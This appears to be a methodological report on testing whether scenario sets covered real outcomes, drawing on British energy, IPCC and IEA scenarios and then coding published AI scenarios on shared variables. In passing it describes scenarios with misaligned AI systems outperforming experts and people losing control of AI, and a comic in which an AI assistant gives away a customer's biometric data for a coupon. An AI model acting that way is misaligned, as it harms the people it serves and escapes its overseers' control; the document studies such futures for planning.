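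Every edition since 2012 had a range that contained the number of electric vehicles in Britain at the end of 2020, which was just over 400,000. The 2017 edition had a wider range because it included a scenario with a large uptake of hybrid vehicles. An edition published in 2012 looked eight years ahead, compared with one year for an edition published in 2019. A list of results by years ahead would show how much of the success came from the later editions, which were easier to get right.

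The company was most wrong about solar power. In 2011 it expected about 1 gigawatt (GW) by 2020, but the country had more than 13 GW by then. One of the company's early scenarios, "Accelerated Growth", had shown solar capacity rising, but the company dropped it in 2013 after consulting stakeholders and published only two scenarios that year. The company concedes that keeping a scenario of high growth and innovation might have helped it recognise solar's potential sooner. It was also slow to anticipate the decline of coal, which had fallen to 6 GW by 2020.

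The company also counts offshore wind as a success, but it compares its scenarios with a government target rather than an outcome. Its 2021 scenarios have 31 to 47 GW in 2030, and the target for that year is 40 GW. Britain had 10.4 GW at the time. The company also says its scenarios help inform government policy, so their agreement with the target is weak evidence of foresight.

### Emissions scenarios of the IPCC

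The IPCC has drawn on four generations of emissions scenarios since 1990. Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Science-policy*, list them as SA90, IS92, SRES and the current framework, which combines social and economic pathways with levels of warming influence in 2100. After the first generation, the American and Russian delegations succeeded in having climate policy excluded from the assumptions, but the current framework includes it again.

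This history affects what a range test can show. If measured emissions fell below the range of a set that excludes climate policy, the modellers might have misjudged the economy, or governments might have adopted climate policies. By contrast, the current framework's pathways run from stringent mitigation to very high emissions, with a warming influence of 1.9 to 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. This range is so wide that containing the outcome would be little evidence of the modellers' foresight.

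Splitting emissions into factors gives a more informative test. A standard formula, the Kaya identity, does this:

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (CO₂ / energy)

If a scenario overstates growth in GDP per person by one percentage point a year and its other factors are correct, its emissions will be about 16 percent too high after 15 years. If energy use per unit of GDP also falls too quickly in the scenario, the two errors can cancel and emissions will look correct.

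*Climate Scenarios are Off Track* compares observed values of these factors with the baseline scenarios in the database for the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. Baseline scenarios assume no new climate policy. Most of them overestimated growth in both carbon dioxide emissions and GDP per person, globally and in most of the IPCC's subregions. The comparison draws on *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, by Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues.

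This finding is about most of the scenarios, so it doesn't establish whether the full range contained the outcome. If nine scenarios in ten were too high and the tenth was too low, the set would still contain it. The finding does show that most scenarios fell on the same side of the outcome, which matters to anyone who treats their median as a best guess. Climate policy could explain some of the gap in emissions, but it is a less obvious explanation for slower growth in GDP per person.

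A separate dispute concerns RCP8.5, the highest of the IPCC's emissions pathways, which relied on a large expansion of coal. *Hits and Misses* (Pielke, 2025) calls its continued use a scandal. Pielke, a co-author of the paper by Burgess and colleagues, points out that energy modellers had moved away from extreme coal futures before the pathway appeared in the peer-reviewed literature. If the test is whether the range contained what happened, the top scenario is not at fault for being higher than the outcome, because the top of a range usually should be. The stronger objection is that the pathway made the range wider than the evidence justified, or that researchers treated an extreme as the expected path.

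### The International Energy Agency and solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes energy scenarios each year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Lopez and colleagues compared the scenarios in the 1993 to 2022 editions with what happened. They separated outlook scenarios, which follow from current policies, from normative ones, which work backwards from a goal such as the Paris Agreement. Pielke finds in their data that the outlook scenarios tracked total global energy demand well. *pv magazine* also reports that the projections of primary and final demand were largely accurate, but that those for renewables, especially solar, were far too low.

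The agency's projections for coal power rose and fell between editions. The outlooks of 2006 to 2008 projected a massive increase, but by 2010 the agency had cut its projection substantially. A range pooled over several editions would therefore be much wider than the range in any single edition. But a government that read only the 2007 edition would not have had the lower figures published three years later.

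The errors on solar power lasted longer. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses Auke Hoekstra's well-known chart of the agency's New Policies Scenario. Each new edition of the scenario started from the higher level of yearly installations that the industry had since reached, then projected that installations would stay roughly at that level.

If annual installations are growing, a projection that holds them flat quickly falls behind. Installations that stay at this year's 10 GW add 50 GW over the next five years, compared with 118 GW if they grow by 30 percent a year. Updating the starting point corrects the first year of the projection but not the growth assumption.

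More recent figures look similar. The IEA's 2025 outlook has solar additions averaging about 540 GW a year in its Current Policies Scenario, close to the 2024 level, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Additions in 2025 then exceeded 600 GW, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. It is too early to call this a miss, because one year doesn't determine a ten-year average and the outlook contains other scenarios.

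The highest solar capacity in any of the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 was 15,500 GW in 2050, in a scenario that reaches net-zero emissions. Installing 600 GW a year from 2026 to 2050 would add 15,000 GW, before counting existing panels or subtracting retired ones. Annual installations would therefore not need to grow much beyond their 2025 level to approach that capacity.

### Which misses survive the reply that scenarios are not forecasts

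Scenario authors often reply that they never meant to predict anything. McDowall and colleagues support this view, arguing that reviewers should judge each set against its own aims, such as showing what it would take to reach a goal, testing what would follow from an event or opening a debate. In Trutnevyte and colleagues' classification, six of the twelve British sets were mainly normative, five explored what might happen and one was a forecast.

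Several of the misses are not errors if the scenarios describe what a goal requires. In the IEA's normative scenarios, global energy demand levels off from about 2020 and nuclear power grows quickly. Demand has kept rising, and nuclear power has been below every such scenario since 2010. On this reading, the gaps show that the world did not do what the goal required. The same applies to household electricity in Tyndall's scenarios, which worked backwards from a 60 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions.

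Experts at the Tyndall workshop disagreed about whether the scenarios' errors on carbon capture and storage (CCS) were reasonable. A climate policy researcher noted that by 2024 CCS was capturing only 0.03 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. An energy modeller countered that it had been reasonable at the time to expect coal plants with CCS, since the oil industry had used the technology for years. A range test cannot settle this, because an assumption that was reasonable at the time can still turn out wrong. It can show that power planners who relied on most of those scenarios would have expected a technology that did not arrive.

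The reply is much weaker when authors claimed that their scenarios spanned the possibilities. The Department of Trade and Industry expected its 1995 scenarios to "encompass the likely range of possible outturns". National Grid ESO says its scenarios are not predictions but represent "a credible range of likely outcomes". The misses on energy demand, solar power and coal therefore count against these scenarios by the standard their authors set.

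If a scenario is conditional on the economy growing by 2 percent a year, the analyst should first check whether it grew by about that much. If it did and the scenario still got energy demand wrong, the error came from the model. If growth was outside the range that the scenarios assumed, the model remains untested, but the set failed to cover the growth that occurred. The British sets that assumed uninterrupted growth failed in this way when the 2008 crisis came.

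Solar power is the clearest case where the criticism holds despite this reply. Pielke notes that actual installations far exceeded even the IEA's normative scenarios. Those scenarios assume that governments pursue climate goals much harder than they have, so one would expect actual growth to lag behind them, as it did for nuclear power. Whatever the IEA meant the scenarios to be, a user who took them as an upper limit on solar growth would have planned for too little solar power.

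The reply also weakens the defence of past scenarios. The low values that helped the British collections contain actual demand came largely from normative work, including Red and the Friends of the Earth scenarios. Analysts who excuse normative scenarios for missing the outcome cannot also count them as evidence of coverage. Without Red, the collection from the 2000s fails the test on energy demand.

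## Why a set can fill its variable space and still miss what happens

The six scenarios that Britain's Department of Trade and Industry published in 1995 included every combination of its three growth rates and two oil prices. Their coverage of those two variables was perfect, yet energy demand later fell outside the scenarios' range. Every diversity or coverage score depends on a chosen list of variables and the values each was allowed to take. A perfect score therefore gives no information about anything missing from the list.

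### How an unlisted variable escapes the score

Suppose an analyst in 1982 describes Britain's energy future with three variables, each high or low: economic growth, the oil price and nuclear power. As with the earlier cube, the best sets of four scenarios score 2.00, the highest possible. In all four scenarios, the state owns the power stations. If the analyst adds ownership as a fourth variable, the distances between the scenarios don't change because ownership is the same in all four, so the score is still 2.00.

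The score is still the average of the smallest distance and the mean distance. With four variables, the best sets of four scenarios have a smallest distance of 2 and a mean of 2.67, so the highest possible score rises to 2.33 and the analyst's set falls from 100 to 86 percent of the maximum. Coverage falls further, from four of eight possible combinations to four of 16. With three variables, each missing combination differed from one of the scenarios on a single variable, but with ownership included, some differ from the nearest scenario on two. The analyst can see this loss only after adding ownership to the list of variables.

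Smith (2018) argues in *Never expect the expectation* that a probability forecast which assumes a perfect model is irrelevant to a decision unless someone also quantifies the effect of the model's imperfections. A coverage score similarly assumes a complete list of variables.

Lists of variables usually reflect current concerns and what a model can calculate. Trutnevyte and colleagues found that British scenario authors began to include futures without nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and that every scenario set after 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, referred to climate change. Almost all the factors that distinguished the scenarios were model inputs or results. Funders also influence the list. At the Tyndall Centre's 2026 workshop, experts from several disciplines told Gharde and colleagues that the bodies commissioning a study set its limits before the modelling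 began. Some added that researchers treated an increase in flying and driving by 2050 as a neutral assumption, but a decrease in either as a political one.

### Four kinds of miss

A scenario set can include a variable but miss the outcome because it covers too narrow a range of values. British scenarios from the 1970s and 1980s varied fuel prices but, according to Trutnevyte and colleagues, included only high oil prices. The price of crude oil then roughly halved in 1986. Rescaling each variable to run from 0 to 1 hides this problem, because 0 stands for the lowest price in the set, even if that price was high.

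Sometimes each value that occurs is within the set's range, but no scenario combines them. Among the British scenarios of the 1970s and 1980s, only the Birmingham case without nuclear power gave gas a growing role, so none combined more gas with nuclear power, as Britain did. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* lists the freedom to choose combinations, such as which level of population growth to pair with other trends, as a source of uncertainty. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* later found that the IPCC report's scenarios underrepresented highly carbon-intensive futures.

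A set can also miss a development that none of its listed variables captures, as happened with privatisation. Modellers still left it out after it happened. The models used for the 1994 and 1999 scenarios were structured much like the 1982 Birmingham model, although the government had since opened the electricity and gas markets to competition. Trutnevyte and colleagues ask whether modellers ignored the change because their parameters could not easily express it, or because they thought it would not affect the results. The scenarios also barely mentioned the decline of heavy industry, which reduced energy demand and weakened the case for large coal plants.

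Finally, a variable can lose its meaning when the thing it measures changes. A scenario written in 1980 for West Germany's energy demand in 2000 has no exact outcome to compare it with, because the country united with East Germany in 1990. An analyst could use figures for the western states or for the whole of Germany, but neither is the country the scenario described.

The meaning of a variable can also change gradually. A coal plant that is 40 percent efficient burns 250 units of fuel to produce 100 units of electricity. If wind farms replace it and supply the same electricity, some statisticians count their output as 100 units of primary energy, while others count 250, the fuel a coal plant would have needed. Primary energy demand falls by 60 percent under the first convention and stays the same under the second. Whether the outcome falls within an old scenario range could depend on which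 convention is used.

Some labels are ambiguous from the start. Gharde and colleagues found that workshop participants meant different things by carbon capture and storage (CCS). An energy modeller meant established components such as pipes and compressors, while a CCS specialist meant many different systems at different stages of readiness. Two scenarios that both have "CCS at scale" would count as identical on that variable, even if one described gas processing and the other coal power.

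An analyst can respond to the first kind of miss by widening the ranges and to the second by checking combinations, but no calculation on the existing list can reveal the other two.

### The chance that every variable is in range

Even without omissions, a long list is hard to cover. Suppose a set describes ten independent variables and each has a 90 percent chance of ending up within the set's range. The chance that all ten do is

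0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If ten independent variables each have a 90 percent chance of falling within the range a scenario set covers, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one will fall outside. For all ten to have a 90 percent chance of being in range together, each would need a chance of about 99 percent. If the variables follow normal distributions, the ranges would have to be about 56 percent wider.

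Correlation changes the result because it makes misses more likely to happen together. The figures in the table hold if the ten variables are jointly normal, each range is centred on its variable's average, and every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation between each pair | Chance that all ten are in range |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 77% |
| 1 | 90% |

Every row has the same expected number of misses, one. With no correlation, the misses are spread over many futures, while with perfect correlation, nine futures in ten have no misses and the remaining one has ten. A planner may find perfect correlation worse, because a deep recession that pushes every variable out of range at once leaves no part of the plan tested.

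With other distributions, the chance that all ten are in range can be below 35 percent. Suppose exactly one of ten competing technologies will dominate, and each has a 10 percent chance of being the winner. If every range excludes dominance, each range has a 90 percent chance of being right, but all ten can never be right together because the winner's range is always wrong.

An outcome can fall within all ten ranges and still be far from every scenario. Dividing each range into a low and a high half gives 1,024 combinations, and five scenarios can cover at most five, or about 0.5 percent. Authors who know how the variables are related can choose the most likely combinations. But if a relationship stops holding, as it did when gas grew without replacing nuclear power, the outcome may be a combination they left out.

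### Taking variables from several groups

One way to widen a narrow list of factors is to ask more people. Trutnevyte and colleagues found that the British sets together covered more factors than any single set, because government, researchers and campaigners chose different ones. The Friends of the Earth scenarios seemed extreme at the time, but they came closer to actual demand than the government's 1979 forecast.

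Groups that use different methods may add more to a scenario set than groups with different employers. New Energy World, a trade magazine, reports that most of the British scenarios from the 2000s came from models that minimise cost. The only group of scenarios to explore demand as low as today's used backcasting, which starts with a future goal and works back to the present. The Tyndall Centre, which produced those scenarios, now recommends a mix of methods and broader commissioning. One success is limited evidence for backcasting, especially since part of the fall in demand had causes that those scenarios did not describe.

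Pooling scenario sets fails when the groups that made them influence one another. The government published an update in 1979 that tried to take into account the views of critics who had attacked its 1978 forecast. Trutnevyte and colleagues observe that this gave the update a much narrower range of futures. Pooling also cannot recover possibilities that every group missed, such as a recession, which none of the twelve sets included.

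Variables that stakeholders contribute can be lost in modelling. Guivarch and colleagues describe a "story-and-simulation" approach in which stakeholders write storylines and modellers translate them into numbers. If a storyline depends on trust in government and the model has no input for it, that part of the story may be missing from the results.

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many variables both groups missed. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

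estimated total = (variables on list A × variables on list B) / variables on both lists

If one group lists 12 variables, another lists 10 and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 20. The groups have named 16 different variables, so about four are missing. But the formula assumes that the groups chose independently and that every variable was equally easy to notice. If they had read the same reports and nine variables overlapped, the estimate would fall to about 13, the number they had already named, and the combined list would look complete even if both groups had missed the same variables.

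### Testing one group's scenarios on another group's list

A hold-out test looks for omissions more directly. The analyst describes one group's scenarios using variables that a second group chose without seeing them, then calculates

hold-out coverage = levels of the second group's variables that appear in the scenarios / all levels of those variables

Suppose the second group has four variables with three levels each, or 12 levels in total. The first group's scenarios include all three levels of one variable, two of another and one of a third, and omit the fourth variable entirely. Their hold-out coverage is 6/12, or 50 percent, even if they cover every level on the first group's own list. The analyst should report the omitted variable separately, because the first group may never have considered it.

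Two British scenario sets from 2000 show what a hold-out test could find. The Department of Trade and Industry varied economic growth and fuel prices. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the government, varied energy demand, nuclear power and carbon capture and storage. Neither body varied the other's factors. The test would have led the department to ask what its scenarios assumed about nuclear power, and the commission what its own assumed about growth. It would not have led either to consider a recession, because neither list of factors included one.

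A low result does not always indicate a serious omission, since the second group's list may contain variables that hardly matter to the first group's users. Most sets will also score lower on another group's list than on their own, so the analyst should compare several sets on the same outside list. Coders can raise the result by guessing values missing from a scenario. This would happen less if two people coded each scenario separately, with "not stated" as an option.

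### Looking for surprises and revising the list

In a structured search for surprises, people name developments that would upset the existing scenarios. The growth of gas-fired power suggests that they should start with options everyone knows about but has dismissed, which Trutnevyte and colleagues call "unexpected knowns". Engineers in the 1980s understood gas-fired power stations well, but the prevailing view was that gas was too valuable to burn for electricity. When the Birmingham modellers removed nuclear power from their model, the results drew attention to the role gas could play. Removing an option that everyone takes for granted is therefore an easy test to run, though this is a single case that researchers identified with hindsight.

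In *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, Parker and Risbey argue that analysts can account for surprise in advance, and that ignoring the risk of it is a common mistake in uncertainty reports. An analyst could, for example, count how often earlier scenario sets missed something important, without knowing what the next miss will be.

*Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) draws on a theory from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who rated possibilities by how surprised a person would be if they happened. Probabilities must add up to 1, so giving some to a new possibility means taking it from the others. Surprise ratings have no fixed total, which makes it easier to add a possibility to a list, though someone still has to think of it.

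A search that finds many possible surprises also creates too many variables to cover. Forty surprises, each of which either happens or does not, make about 1.1 trillion combinations. Analysts have to choose among them and may drop the ones that seem least plausible, which is how British modellers overlooked gas.

Regular revision can add variables as their importance becomes clear, but only if the scenario developers reconsider which variables to include. When the Department of Trade and Industry updated its scenarios in 2000, it changed some parameter values but kept growth rates and oil prices as its axes. The government's 2002 Energy Review added governance, years after privatisation, and Trutnevyte and colleagues suggest the addition may have been a response to events.

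Revised scenarios can also repeat an old mistake with a new technology. The modeller at the Tyndall workshop who defended past optimism about CCS was "absolutely certain" that scenarios now make the same mistake with carbon dioxide removal.

Most of this evidence comes from what past groups happened to do, so it is weaker than evidence from a planned comparison. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of research that evaluates scenarios, ends with the areas where researchers still need more evidence. A useful trial would give several teams the same information from a past year, assign each a different remedy, and compare how many later developments each team listed.

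### Whether a score gives false assurance

Critics can argue that a coverage score makes an incomplete set look complete. An experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) gives them some support. Participants saw fault trees, diagrams that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into four to eight branches, including insufficient battery charge, a defective fuel system and "all other problems". They were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out.

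Participants, some of them experienced mechanics, estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. When the researchers removed three branches, participants should have moved the failures from those branches to "all other problems". The mechanics increased that category by only about half as much as they should have, and people without their training did worse. Readers of a scenario set may also underestimate what it leaves out, and a coverage score of 95 percent would give them even less reason to look for omissions.

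Authors also have an incentive to keep their lists of variables short. If the earlier example had ten more independent variables, the chance of having everything in range would fall from 35 to 12 percent. A group that listed 20 variables would appear to have done worse than one that listed ten, even though it had considered more.

Defenders of these scores can reply that critics can correct an explicit list, and that a set without one can create false assurance just as easily. The government claimed that its 1978 energy paper covered "a wide range of possible futures", although the paper contained a single forecast and no score. Because the paper stated its assumptions about growth and demand, a research institute and Friends of the Earth could publish alternatives within a few years.

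This reply works better for some omissions than for others. The 1978 critics challenged the value of a variable already on the list, and none of them added ownership. The fault trees were also explicit lists, yet most of what they omitted went unnoticed. Publishing a list therefore helps mainly when someone compares it with a different one, so a hold-out test is a better safeguard than disclosure alone.

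Anyone who publishes a score can reduce the risk by printing beside it the variable list, the assumptions that all the scenarios share, and the result on at least one outside list. For the department's 1995 scenarios, this would have meant reporting full coverage of three growth rates and two oil prices, and stating that the economy grew in all six. A planner could then have asked for a seventh scenario with a recession.

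## Coding published AI scenarios on common variables

A hold-out test or a diversity score for AI scenarios needs several sets described on the same variables. The organisations that publish AI scenarios choose their own variables, time horizons and formats, so coders have to read the texts and translate them into common codes. They also need to know how each set was built, because the authors have published reasons for leaving out some combinations of values.

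### How the authors built their sets

The five scenarios for 2030 that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026 are the easiest to code, because the office scored each one from 1 to 5 on its six uncertainties. The office developed them from its 2023 set. It reviewed the underlying uncertainties, separated labour displacement from adoption, rewrote the evidence and updated four of the old scenarios. It merged the fifth into "Take-Off", in which misaligned AI systems outperform human experts, and added "Augmented Growth", in which AI mostly helps workers, to balance risks with opportunities. The scenarios assume no policy intervention by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against them. The set therefore excludes futures in which new British regulation succeeds.

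CFG's *The future of AI* also has five scenarios, each with two endings. According to its methodology, CFG began with 25 parameters and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. Each parameter is either true or false, so there are 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

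CFG then discarded pairs and triplets of values that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions. Together, the four rules it lists leave 210 combinations. Its staff grouped these into ten narratives by discussion, then revised the narratives after feedback from 20 experts. This grouping relied on judgment, so another team could apply the same four rules and end up with different scenarios.

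Policy Horizons Canada, a foresight organisation within the Canadian government, published *Foresight on AI* in February 2026. It develops four scenarios about daily life and work from 20 insights in an earlier report, rather than from a grid, and tells them partly through comics, letters and short stories. In one comic, an AI assistant finds a pizza coupon and hands over the customer's biometric data to get it. The storytelling makes the scenarios vivid, but they contain nothing about cooperation between countries.

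The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* describes three projections for 2026 to 2029, which differ only in how fast AI capabilities improve. Unlike the other three organisations, the institute gives probabilities: 5 percent for a plateau, 50 percent for progress at the current pace and 45 percent for acceleration. It calls the projections "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", which is reasonable for the speed of progress. But it treats adoption and society's response as consequences of speed, so it describes only one kind of labour market for each speed, though several are possible.

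### What an earlier review coded

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, show how to code a large and inconsistent body of scenario work. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025. Of 555 records, 59 were full papers that used scenarios to explore the effects of emerging technologies. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, all but one of which appeared in 2022 or later.

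The most common purpose, in 22 of the 59 papers, was to learn what stakeholders need and value. Another 12 helped marginalised groups imagine technological futures, ten tried to provoke ethical reflection, ten anticipated threats and five explored reactions to novel technologies. These counts classify how researchers use scenarios, not which futures the scenarios contain or omit. The search covered only the ACM library, which excludes the sets that governments and think tanks publish themselves.

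The screening procedure is worth copying. Two authors screened abstracts in batches of 50 until their decisions matched closely, then one of them screened the remaining 355. Their agreement score of 0.94 out of a possible 1 covers only the decision to include or exclude an abstract. Deciding whether a story describes low, medium or high adoption of AI is harder, so coders will probably agree less often.

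### Rules to fix before reading

The coders first need an inclusion rule, such as including every English-language set published since January 2025 by a public body or research organisation that describes how AI might change society as a whole. They should keep only the latest version of each set. Otherwise the Government Office for Science would count twice, with four scenarios that are largely revisions of one another.

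Coders next have to choose a unit. CFG's collection has five scenarios with two endings each, so it can count as five or ten. Endings are the better unit because the two endings of a scenario can differ sharply. But they share the same early years, so coding the whole story would make them look more alike than they are. Coders should instead code each variable at a fixed date or at the end of the story.

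The point in a scenario's timeline at which it is coded can change the result. In "Decentralised mayhem", one of the endings to CFG's "Plateau" scenario, a powerful model whose weights anyone can download spreads across the internet in late 2027. By mid-2028, the United States, the EU and China have banned the open publication of large models. A coder would record an open market in 2027 but a shift towards closed providers by the end of the scenario. Time horizons also differ between collections. The office's scenarios end in 2030, while several of the Canadian stories take place in 2035.

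Each level then needs a definition that works for every collection. The Government Office for Science's scores do not provide one because they are relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030, so a score of 1 on adoption still means widespread use. CFG gives absolute thresholds for some parameters, such as more than a billion people using AI every week, or American unemployment at least five percentage points higher because of AI. Absolute thresholds are easier to apply consistently, but they can go out of date. The office reports that ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so a threshold of one billion may soon no longer distinguish between scenarios.

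Coders also need a code for "not stated". Without it, they may enter a middle level for every variable a scenario omits, and the set will appear to contain many moderate futures. One of CFG's rules creates a similar problem. It discards futures in which AI research has not been automated and no reliable alignment method exists, on the grounds that alignment matters less there. Taken literally, the rule means that researchers have solved alignment in every slow-progress future that remains. Coding alignment as "not relevant" in these futures would be more accurate than coding it as "solved".

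Two people should code every scenario independently before they discuss it. Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Barnett and colleagues report, corrects their agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders classify 20 scenarios on six variables and agree on 96 of the 120 codes, or 80 percent. If both use "low", "middle", "high" and "not stated" equally often, chance agreement is 25 percent and kappa is 0.73. If both use "not stated" 70 percent of the time and each of the other codes 10 percent of the time, chance agreement rises to 52 percent and kappa falls to 0.58. The same rate of agreement can therefore give a lower kappa when the texts leave many variables unstated. It helps to report agreement on whether a text states a variable separately from agreement on the level.

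### Counting combinations and counting pairs

Six variables with three levels each give 3⁶, or 729, combinations. Twenty scenarios can occupy at most 20 of them, or 2.7 percent. Coverage must therefore fall between 0.1 and 2.7 percent, so it is a poor measure of how well the authors chose their scenarios.

Software testers face the same problem with a program that has six settings and three options for each. They rarely have time to test all 729 configurations, but many faults appear whenever two particular options occur together, whatever the other settings are. Testers therefore often choose a small number of configurations that include every pair of options at least once. Six variables form 15 pairs, and each pair of variables has nine pairs of levels:

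pairs of levels = 15 × 9 = 135

pair coverage = pairs of levels that appear in at least one scenario / 135

One scenario contains 15 of these pairs, one for each pair of variables. Twelve well-chosen scenarios can include all 135, so a collection of 20 could reach full pair coverage while containing less than 3 percent of the combinations. Twenty scenarios with levels picked at random would include about 122 pairs on average.

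The office's own scores allow a quick test. The table groups scores of 1 and 2 as low (L), 3 as middle (M), and 4 and 5 as high (H).

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | L | M | H | L | L | M |
| Open Frontier | L | H | L | M | M | L |
| Augmented Growth | M | M | H | H | L | H |
| Transformation Economy | M | L | H | H | H | L |
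| Take-Off | H | L | L | H | H | L |

These five scenarios contain 62 of the 135 pairs, or 46 percent. No set of five could contain more than 75, and five random scenarios would contain about 60. By this measure, the office's set is hardly more varied than a random one, though a random set would probably include combinations that make no sense. The figure is low partly because no scenario has middling security, which rules out 15 pairs.

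The total of 62 pairs depends on how the scores are grouped. If only 1 counts as low and only 5 as high, the same scenarios contain 68 pairs. The office's documents also give two scores for distribution in "Slow Burn", a 3 in the narrative and a 2 in an annex, and using the 2 would raise the total to 63. Differences of a few pairs between collections are therefore not meaningful.

Pair coverage can also show what a user loses by using only part of a published set. According to a Government Office for Science case study, Britain's health department assumed high capability and used only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". Those three contain 36 pairs. The department still listed adoption as an uncertainty, but all three score 4 or 5 on it. Unless the department varied adoption when it adapted the stories, it did not test its plans against a future in which AI is powerful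 but hospitals are slow to use it.

The measure can mislead when a set is small. Suppose one of the appliedAI Institute's three projections were low on all six variables, one middle and one high, because everything followed the speed of progress. No pair would repeat, so the projections would contain 45 pairs, the most that any three scenarios can contain, even though no variable would move independently of the others. A list of the missing pairs would reveal the problem, since it would include every combination of a high level with a low one.

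Full pair coverage also doesn't guarantee that every combination of three levels appears. Six variables have 540 of these triples, and 20 scenarios can contain at most 400. A collection might include scenarios that pair high capability with weak security, high capability with close cooperation, and weak security with close cooperation, but no scenario with all three. A treaty negotiator might care a great deal about that missing scenario, in which governments work together and still cannot control the technology.

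### Eleven futures on four variables

The next table adds other collections to the office's five scenarios. It includes the two endings of CFG's "Plateau", in which AI progress slows, and the four Canadian scenarios. Apart from the office's own scores, one coder assigned the codes in a single reading, so they illustrate the method and are not a finding about the field. A dash means "not stated".

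| Future | Capability | Security | Adoption | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | L | H | L | L |
| Open Frontier | L | L | M | M |
| Augmented Growth | M | H | H | L |
| Transformation Economy | M | H | H | H |
| Take-Off | H | L | H | H |
| A bright winter (CFG) | L | H | M | L |
| Decentralised mayhem (CFG) | L | L | M | – |
| AI everywhere all at once (Canada) | – | – | H | – |
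| Wired for connection (Canada) | – | – | H | – |
| Algorithms in the shadows (Canada) | – | L | H | – |
| Automation's ripples and riptides (Canada) | – | – | H | M |

Capability is low if AI remains weaker than skilled people at important cognitive tasks, middle if it matches an average person at most of them, and high if it outperforms experts at nearly all. Security is high if people keep control of AI systems and contain most harm. Displacement is low if AI mainly helps workers and high if it replaces large numbers of them.

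Four variables with three levels each have 54 possible pairs of levels, and the eleven futures contain 28 of them. In the next table, the first letter gives the level of the first variable, so LH for capability and security means low capability with high security.

| Variables | Pairs present | Pairs absent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and security | LL, LH, MH, HL | LM, ML, MM, HM, HH |
| Capability and adoption | LL, LM, MH, HH | LH, ML, MM, HL, HM |
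| Capability and displacement | LL, LM, ML, MH, HH | LH, MM, HL, HM |
| Security and adoption | LM, LH, HL, HM, HH | LL, ML, MM, MH |
| Security and displacement | LM, LH, HL, HH | LL, ML, MM, MH, HM |
| Adoption and displacement | LL, ML, MM, HL, HM, HH | LM, LH, MH |

The office's scenarios account for 25 of the 28 pairs. The two CFG endings add two, and the four Canadian scenarios add one, partly because the Canadian scenarios leave so much unstated. Ten of their 16 codes are dashes, and two of the scenarios contribute no pairs because each has a code for only one variable.

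Absent pairs are not in themselves evidence of a shared blind spot, so it is more useful to ask why particular pairs are absent. Assigning the stated levels at random would have produced about 30 pairs from the same number of codes. Nine of the 26 absent pairs are missing because one level, middling security, never appears.

Another coder could reasonably have chosen differently for two of the codes. In "Decentralised mayhem", a new AI system works reliably over long periods, so another coder might rate capability as middling, which would add two pairs. In the last Canadian scenario, AI agents end up in most workflows, but only after workplaces adopt AI, abandon it and adopt it again. Changing the adoption code there from high to middle would remove one pair. With so few scenarios, changing a single code can affect the number of pairs as much as adding a whole collection.

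### Impossible, unimportant or overlooked

A pair is impossible if the definitions contradict each other or if one condition rules out the other. High displacement with low adoption is nearly impossible, because AI can hardly replace workers if few employers use it. For this reason, the office raised the adoption score of "Transformation Economy" from 3 to 5 when it updated the scenario. But the pair is possible if the scores describe a single country, because a call centre there could close when foreign competitors use AI, even if hardly any domestic firms do.

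Apparent contradictions should be checked against the variables' definitions. CFG discards futures with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. Its table defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and a narrow lead as the leading American developer being less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conflict if the front-runner is American, but a Chinese front-runner meets both definitions, because an American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead. Read literally, CFG's rule excludes a future with a clear Chinese lead that its own definitions allow.

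Other combinations are missing because the scenario writers judged them unimportant or unlikely. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do not lead to large-scale misuse. It says these futures are plausible, but that misuse is more relevant to policy. The omission makes sense for a government preparing for emergencies, but it is a problem for one deciding whether to restrict open models, because a restriction would do the most harm in the futures left out.

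CFG's notation for this rule also contradicts its explanation. The notation marks open models with inadequate guardrails, the case CFG meant to keep. A coder who relied on the notation would record the wrong gap, so it helps to check each rule against the scenarios CFG later published.

A group's judgment that a future is implausible carries less weight if another group has published a similar scenario. CFG considers an arms race unrealistic unless AI can greatly accelerate AI research, because governments would otherwise not make AI a national security priority. In the office's "Open Frontier", AI progress slows and AI does not fully automate research, yet the world has split into American and Chinese spheres and state cyberwarfare is driving escalation. The match is inexact because CFG's definition of an arms race requires huge government projects, but a coder should still record an arms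 race without greatly accelerated AI research as disputed among authors, not impossible.

An absent pair may be an oversight if the definitions allow it and no author gives a reason for leaving it out. The authors may still have considered it, so the next step is to ask them. The table sorts five of the absent pairs this way.

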